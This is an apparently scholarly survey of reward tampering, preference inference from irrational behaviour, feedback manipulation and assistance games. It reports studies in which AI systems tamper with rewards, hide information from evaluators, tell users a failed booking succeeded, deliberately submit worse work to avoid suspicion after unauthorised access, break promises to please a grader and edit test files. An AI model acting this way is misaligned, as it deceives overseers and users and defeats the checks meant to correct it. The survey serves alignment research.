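A system can also corrupt its feedback through its own actions. A language model that grades its own work is an extreme case, since it can report full marks for anything. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models that graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward, grades for summaries exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came from an external measure instead, the gap was about 0.55. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate it but left much ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades anyway, for instance to influence whether developers deploy them.

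Often the system can influence every external measure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by separating the action a system takes from the action it asks a supervisor about. The supervisor gives each action an approval score that reflects its long-term consequences, so the system only has to choose the action with the highest score. At each step, the system independently draws one action to take and one to ask about, and it learns only from the score it receives for the one it asks about.

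Suppose the system can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the system receives. It does each half the time. If it asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. If it chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, tampering adds 10 to half of the scores for each action. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

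Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agents can push the blocks. Standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes and an average return of 1.0. Learning from approval without decoupling reduced tampering to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%, with a return of 13.7. An agent with secure rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Using a trained detector to penalise tampering did not help. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

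The guarantee requires tampering to affect all answers equally. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, perhaps because it persuades the supervisor that tampering is good. If the system tampers half the time, tampering scores 5 on average and working scores 1. If it tampers only 5% of the time, tampering scores 0.5 on average, which is less than working scores. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that decoupling may still work when such actions are rare to begin with. The approval also has to be accurate. In the experiment, it came from a network trained on the true rewards, but people would have to judge actions they never see carried out.

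*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, leaving out later rewards. In one test, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The data are artificial, and nationality perfectly predicts the decision that earns the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, while MONA did not.

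The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used the result in place of the forecast. The frozen model was separate from the one being trained, but the summary could still influence its decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing what it leads to. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that fools the overseer, such as an answer that wins approval by agreeing with a user's mistake.

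## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to infer what people want by working backwards from their behaviour to a reward function, instead of relying on ratings or reward signals. This approach usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random slips, as in the Boltzmann model. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a system that interprets these as preferences will help people make more of them.

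In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could infer a person's wishes and mistakes together. They proved that a person's behaviour is compatible with any wishes, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Planners and rewards

Their first premise is that behaviour has two ingredients. A reward function says what a person wants, and a planner turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the resulting policy, then

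p(R) = π

The second premise makes the learner's task easier by assuming that it already knows the whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The learner therefore has nothing to gain from further observation and only has to split π into p and R.

A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. For any reward function, some planner produces the person's observed policy, such as one that outputs that policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards also applies, so whatever the machine does, its regret could be at least half the worst possible regret.

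Suppose somebody knows that a film is bad and stays up to watch it anyway. Friends would say that this person would rather sleep but has poor self-control at night. Three other pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, in this situation and every other:

| Planner | Reward function | The viewer, on this account | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows fixed habits whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Cares about neither film nor sleep | Anything, since every outcome scores 0 |
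| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to watch the bad film | Keep the person doing what they already do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates the film and always picks what they hate | Get the person to do anything else |

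Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The friends' explanation can also be reversed, so that the viewer wants less sleep and has a planner that acts on every wish as the original planner would act on its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Several theories often fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the principle that scientists should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

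The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the friends' explanation needs considerably more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of this bias for each product. Judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgement of their own values can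 change with the order of the questions. They conclude that a reasonable explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

The argument against the friends' explanation depends on this second step, which is only a conjecture. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so if the friends' explanation were the simplest, a rival 200 bits longer would have almost no chance. Showing that the explanation is complicated isn't enough, because the behaviour is complicated too. If the brain contained a reward function and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe what the person does. If showing complexity were enough, a similar argument would count against discovering the laws of physics, since a "law" that lists every event also fits the evidence. But the brain may well not divide neatly into a reward function and a planner,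 and then its shortest description wouldn't distinguish values from defects.

The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it adds only two minus signs. If encoding them takes ten bits, the prior makes the mirror image about a thousand times less likely than the original, and no observation can change that ratio.

The ratio also depends on the programming language. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do things like apply a planner or reverse a sign, but researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable". In ordinary science, the choice of language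 matters less as data accumulate, because wrong theories make wrong predictions. Here the choice always matters, because all the pairs make the same predictions. Designing a language to favour the right pair would require already knowing it.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The indifferent pair still counts as simple when the measure includes a program's running time, since it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

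### Adding normative assumptions

A normative assumption favours one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. We can't test such an assumption by observation, so the post *Normative assumptions* treats it as part of the definition of what a person values.

The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose an option more often the more they want it. If the viewer picks the bad film over sleep on five nights out of seven, a learner with β set to 1 assigns the film a value 0.92 higher than that of sleep.

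Another possible assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If the viewer says the next morning that going to bed would have been better, the learner can reject every pair in which the film was at least as good as sleep. This removes the indifferent and greedy pairs but leaves the anti-greedy pair, in which the viewer hates the film.

*Normative assumptions* gives an example in which a person's statements do not settle what they prefer. The person randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the phone. Under the normative assumption that expressed regret is accurate, they prefer the sword. But they could still be anti-rational, wanting to lie about this preference and failing. To rule that out, the learner has to see whether they try to get the sword across many variations of the experiment. The simpler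 explanation is then that the person is rational and means what they say, so favouring simple explanations helps once the learner has a normative assumption.

Expressed regret isn't always accurate. People may hide their disappointment with a present from the relative who gave it. The learner could ask people when their expressed regret is genuine, but it would then have to assume their answers are correct. A second *Normative assumptions* post considers answers, emotions and narratives as further evidence.

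How a person reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and judge from his confidence that she will lose. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. To use her reasoning as evidence, a learner would have to know what the relevant states of her brain represent.

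### If people can do it, why can't a machine?

People infer one another's values all the time. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), even 18-month-old infants seem to allow for others' mistakes when working out their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer values and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. Their theorem does not rule out a machine inferring values too, if it has suitable assumptions. Assumptions that work between people in familiar situations may still fail in situations no one has experienced.

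*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts the theorem but proposes a stronger assumption, that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. Many apparent biases would then be sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases were efficient in the environments where people evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it equates human goals with those of evolution.

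Partial knowledge of people's irrationality may be enough for some purposes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid. A few actions often fit several explanations, but these matched the range of explanations that people gave. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given the correct type of irrationality with learners that always modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the Boltzmann learner wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

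It is hard to infer from people's behaviour how they are irrational. Rohin Shah (interviewed in Filan, 2020) tried to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues found this difficult without prior knowledge.

Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the arbitrary zero point and unit of a reward function. Other ambiguities disappear when the learner observes the person in more environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant. But this result requires knowing how the person plans, and observing more environments doesn't help to separate what the person wants from their mistakes.

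In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different film genres. They assume only that the viewer's average regret falls towards zero. A recommender that copies the viewer's last choice then does almost as well as the viewer. If the viewer loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 films, the recommender loses at most 101. But it can't recover the full reward function. If the viewer settles on thrillers, the recommender can't tell whether they like comedies almost as much or not at all, which would matter if thrillers became unavailable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the recommender can recover more of the reward function if the viewer's choices approach the Boltzmann model.

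A machine can safely copy a person's choices only if the person chooses well. Christiano points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that it is hard for a machine to find a better policy than that of the person it learns from. To help a late-night viewer choose better, the machine has to decide which of the viewer's choices were mistakes.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

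No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this distortion as a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how actions change the world, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between almost any two reward functions.

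Suppose somebody on a slippery floor keeps trying to walk right. They go straight right 98% of the time and slip diagonally to the right 2% of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight step and 99 for a diagonal one. Under both, a step to the left gets the negative of the reward for the matching step to the right. An attempt to go right is worth 1 on average under either function, since 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1, so the person behaves the same way. A learner that models the floor as dry may infer that straight steps to the right have positive reward, when under the second function their reward is negative.

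The same problem arises with the discount rate, which determines how much less a reward counts when it comes later. A gain of 891 followed one step later by a loss of 1,000 is worth 1 in total if the loss counts at 89% of its full value, but −9 if it counts at 90%.

Both examples need extreme rewards that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate's results are about the worst case, and they suggest that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward function isn't one of them.

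They also prove that the errors a Boltzmann learner can tolerate are those where the person behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes errors of this kind, such as a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task. Misjudging β is another tolerable error, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proved. If the person's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large, which rank policies in the same way. A wrong β did badly mislead the learner in the earlier thermostat example, because that learner had seen only one action. The scale of the rewards also matters when a system trades them off against something else, such as a KL penalty.

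A single β may not describe a person's choices, because the apparent noise that Benavoli and colleagues attribute to incomparable options varies from one pair of options to another.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They do prove that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof needs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

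expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

The first assumption is that the data determine a unique reward function. The second, log-concavity, roughly means that once increasing a reward parameter starts to make an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again. The number c measures how strongly this holds. If c is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, or an error of about 0.1 in a single parameter.

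The bound can still be loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the divergence only to about 9.1. If c = 4, that allows a squared error as high as 4.5, which guarantees nothing about a parameter between 0 and 1.

The experimental results were more encouraging. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model of the players came closer to how they actually played, the error in the inferred reward fell. However, the learner only had to infer one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad.

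Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward function, and that the numerical distance between two reward functions can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for watching the film differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite choices. The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results depend on. Improving the human model should therefore help most when designers can already narrow the objective to a few parameters. Neither paper shows that a better human model would be enough for learning human values in general.

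### What language models can learn from text

Researchers face the same problem when they study what language models prefer. A model that cooperates in a game may care about the other player or have misjudged what that player will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates models' preferences together with limits on their decision-making, such as short-sighted planning and random lapses. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Good predictions support the combined model, but a different combination of preferences and limits could predict the choices equally well.

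Language models also learn from text in which people call their choices mistakes, temptations or regrets. A model may therefore be able to predict that most people would call the late film a lapse. This gives it access to many of the normative assumptions people share, which Armstrong and Mindermann's learner lacked.

More text of the same kind won't necessarily remove the remaining ambiguity, just as more labels could not show whether raters were biased. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about archives of observations, and adds that direct, reliable statements of preference can resolve the ambiguity. But someone has to decide which statements are reliable, since people may condemn late-night films in writing to seem disciplined.

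## Systems that influence their own feedback

A system that acts on people, rather than only observing them, can change the evidence it learns from. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily, and rates it every week. The assistant could raise its ratings in three ways besides helping her. It could write five stars into the file that stores them. It could tell Alice that a fried dinner was low in fat. Or it could soothe her worries about her health until she is sincerely happy with fast food.

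Influence is any change that the system's actions cause in the people or the channel giving feedback, and manipulation is the objectionable kind. All three examples are influence. Writing to the file is wireheading, which means altering the reward signal itself. The false claim about fat misleads the judge without changing what the judge wants, while soothing Alice's worries does change what the judge wants.

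Engineers can protect the file from tampering, or use decoupled feedback so that the system gains nothing by tampering. Alice can check the label on the dinner. But none of these measures helps once she has stopped caring, because her high ratings then accurately reflect what she wants.

Wang and colleagues likewise separate exploiting a judge's biases from tampering with tests, logs and observation channels. They expect more tampering as models become more capable. One system can do both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

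### Learning processes that a system can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the reward function that parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's, because the example assumes that reward is easier to earn in banking.

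A learning process gives each reward function R a probability, based on the history h of what the system has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system's actions can reveal but not change. Writing μ for a possible environment, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. A process is unriggable if the system can't change the reward function it will learn on average, whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. What the child knows about the parents determines which kind of process this is:

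| What the child knows beforehand | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

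With separate coin tosses, the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But in families where the parents disagree, the reward function depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the family determines it.

When the child knows that the mother will say banker, the child can choose the easier goal by asking her, and would do so even at the expense of some reward. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and 1 by asking the father, and so asks her. But without that reduction, the child would have got 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor one, so the choice is worse under both. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss of this kind, and that any riggable process does for some reassignment of its reward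 functions.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a white win when it plays black, and vice versa. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But the program now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

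A system may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a small grid with money, worth 10 under a "banker" reward function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under a "doctor" reward function. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent could ask either parent which function to follow, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent stayed away from them. Its learning process gave each function a 50% probability until it heard an answer, so it walked to the money for an apparent reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct function it earned −0.1, but going to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

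The proposed solution is to define the target as a fact that the system can't affect. A system told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the target is instead what somebody would have written if the system had never been switched on. In the grid, an agent with this kind of target went straight to the stethoscope.

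The disadvantage is that designers have to specify much more in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### The model that predicts feedback best

A system may also work out for itself how feedback relates to values. Demski, who proposed learning at several levels, describes two models it could arrive at. In the literal model, feedback defines people's values. In the fallible model, feedback is a report of people's values that persuasion or deceit can distort.

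The literal model tends to predict feedback better, because the fallible model has to get both the values and the distortion right. Suppose a sales pitch persuades 18 of 20 people to approve a purchase. The literal model, fitted to earlier pitches, predicts that 90% will approve. The fallible model correctly puts approval on reflection at 30%, but its estimate of the pitch's effect is too low, so it predicts 60%. Bayesian updating then multiplies the odds in favour of the literal model by about 92. If the fallible model had described the pitch perfectly, it would also have predicted 90%, and the odds would not have changed.

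Yet the literal model treats all approval as genuine, including approval won by manipulation, so a system that uses this model has no reason to avoid the pitch. Designers could start the system with a strong preference for the fallible model, but each mistake in that model's account of persuasion would weaken the preference. Demski doesn't prove that ordinary feedback can't solve the problem, but concludes that people need a way to object to how the system reasons about feedback.

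### Misleading the judge

An agent can benefit from deceiving the person who evaluates it, even when that person isn't gullible. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so an empty log could result from either a clean installation or a hidden failure.

Suppose a clean installation is worth 5 and a failure −5, and the person thinks that one empty log in ten hides a failure. An empty log then scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, while a visible error scores −5. Greater suspicion reduces the gain from hiding errors, but some gain remains unless the person is certain that every empty log hides a failure. Suspicion also penalises honest work, since a clean installation with an empty log scores 4 instead of 5. The agent could therefore raise its score by filling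 the log with reassuring details that nobody needs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test with real people. They used reward models learned from human judgements to train one model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained another model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick checks that people make. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

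| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers and programs. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

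Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how much can be learned about ordinary RLHF from these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code had cut the passages off so early that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage. When they reran the training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

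They then repeated one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or run corrected training for the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

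Wen, the study's first author, said that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design. Even so, the experiment mainly shows what happens when neither the model nor the judge can tell which answer is right. In that case, training can do little except make the answers more persuasive. Developers could face the same situation without any coding error by training models on tasks their raters can't check.

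### Optimising for users' approval

Users' ratings are free for developers, but users see less than trained raters and often want validation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They updated the chatbot after each round of conversations and used the new version in the next round.

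In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear this. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

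Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved badly only with them. Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gullible, a test of 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of missing them all. The trained chatbots also often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

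Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show which behaviors training can produce when feedback rewards them, but not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions and acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic. In one such setting, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly.

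A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

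The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people who tried it in a limited comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update without a specific test for flattery. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because the new reward had already optimised for the same kind of judgement. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but consider it importantly different from training on paid raters' judgements.

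### Siding with the grader

A model may do what its developers intend or do whatever it expects to score well. These are hard to tell apart when the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured this dependence by changing those beliefs.

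Researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and discussion threads about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies follow the leadership, the first will use single quotation marks and the second will use double ones. If both follow the grader, the reverse will happen.

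The documents had to include two opposed parties, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. Training on documents also avoids stating the preference in the prompt, where a capable model may recognise it as a test. The method usually identified the correct party in three models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a known party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

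They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

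Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
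| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to cheat. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. A model like this may pass an honesty test because it expects honesty to be rewarded, but behave differently when nobody is grading it.

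The size of the effect varies widely between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to edit the test files. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the documents changed the models in other ways. But they checked whether the later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and neither explained the trend.

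### Which self should count

If a system changes what a person wants, it is unclear whether to judge the system by the person's old preferences or their new ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a reward function that can change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

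| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's self at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's final self | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's initial self | Early views become locked in, and the system may still change the person |
| The selves the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve beyond that path, and may still push them off it |
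| The self at each moment, provided the system leaves the person's development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| The current self, looking one step ahead | Influence can pay off immediately, and the system can't plan |
| One self chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every self the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

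Suppose a recommender system could turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates conspiracy videos at −100, but once they have influenced him he rates each further video at +100. If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, three videos score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore does best by converting him, even though he would have refused at the start. If everything is scored by his final preferences, conversion is favoured after a single video. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it and the answer may already have persuaded them.

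Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him the videos and pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. The objective can also make a system change someone in ways their later self objects to. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. A system that serves his initial self will push him into poetry and keep him there.

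Shortening the system's planning horizon does not reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to sacrifice immediate reward to convert Bob, but it will choose clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and erodes the user's trust later. A longer horizon lets the system account for that loss of trust, but also makes slower forms of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which influence can change a person's reward function once and irreversibly. A system that evaluates each moment by the person's reward function at that moment will make the change if its horizon is long enough and the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it.

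The mathematics alone doesn't determine which influence is objectionable. Bob's numbers could also describe someone who values each physiotherapy session at −100 at first and at +100 after getting used to it. Most people would approve of an assistant that encouraged the first session. Distinguishing the two cases requires a normative assumption about which changes are legitimate, even with complete knowledge of what the person wants before and after the change.

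The last objective in the table is meant to avoid that judgement by allowing only influence that no possible self would consider worse than inaction. It would permit lessons that both the beginner and the expert value. But Bob's possible selves disagree about every video, so the system can do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show only that each objective can fail. Neither these examples nor the other experiments measure how much any deployed system changes what people want, since Williams and colleagues simulated their users and Wen and colleagues asked people to judge correctness. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people often help one another without settling which version of a person's preferences should count.

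## Keeping the objective uncertain and deferring to people

People often help one another without knowing exactly what the other person wants, because they can watch, ask and accept correction. Some researchers want machines to work the same way. Designers would have the machine serve an objective that only the people it works for know, instead of giving it one directly. The machine's own calculations should then lead it to defer, which means letting a person decide or correct it when it could have acted on its own estimate of what they want.

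### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ, such as how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. The robot learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things for itself. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee.

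In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, without considering that the robot is watching. In an assistance game, the person can gain by teaching the robot. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In simulated navigation tasks, robots performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones.

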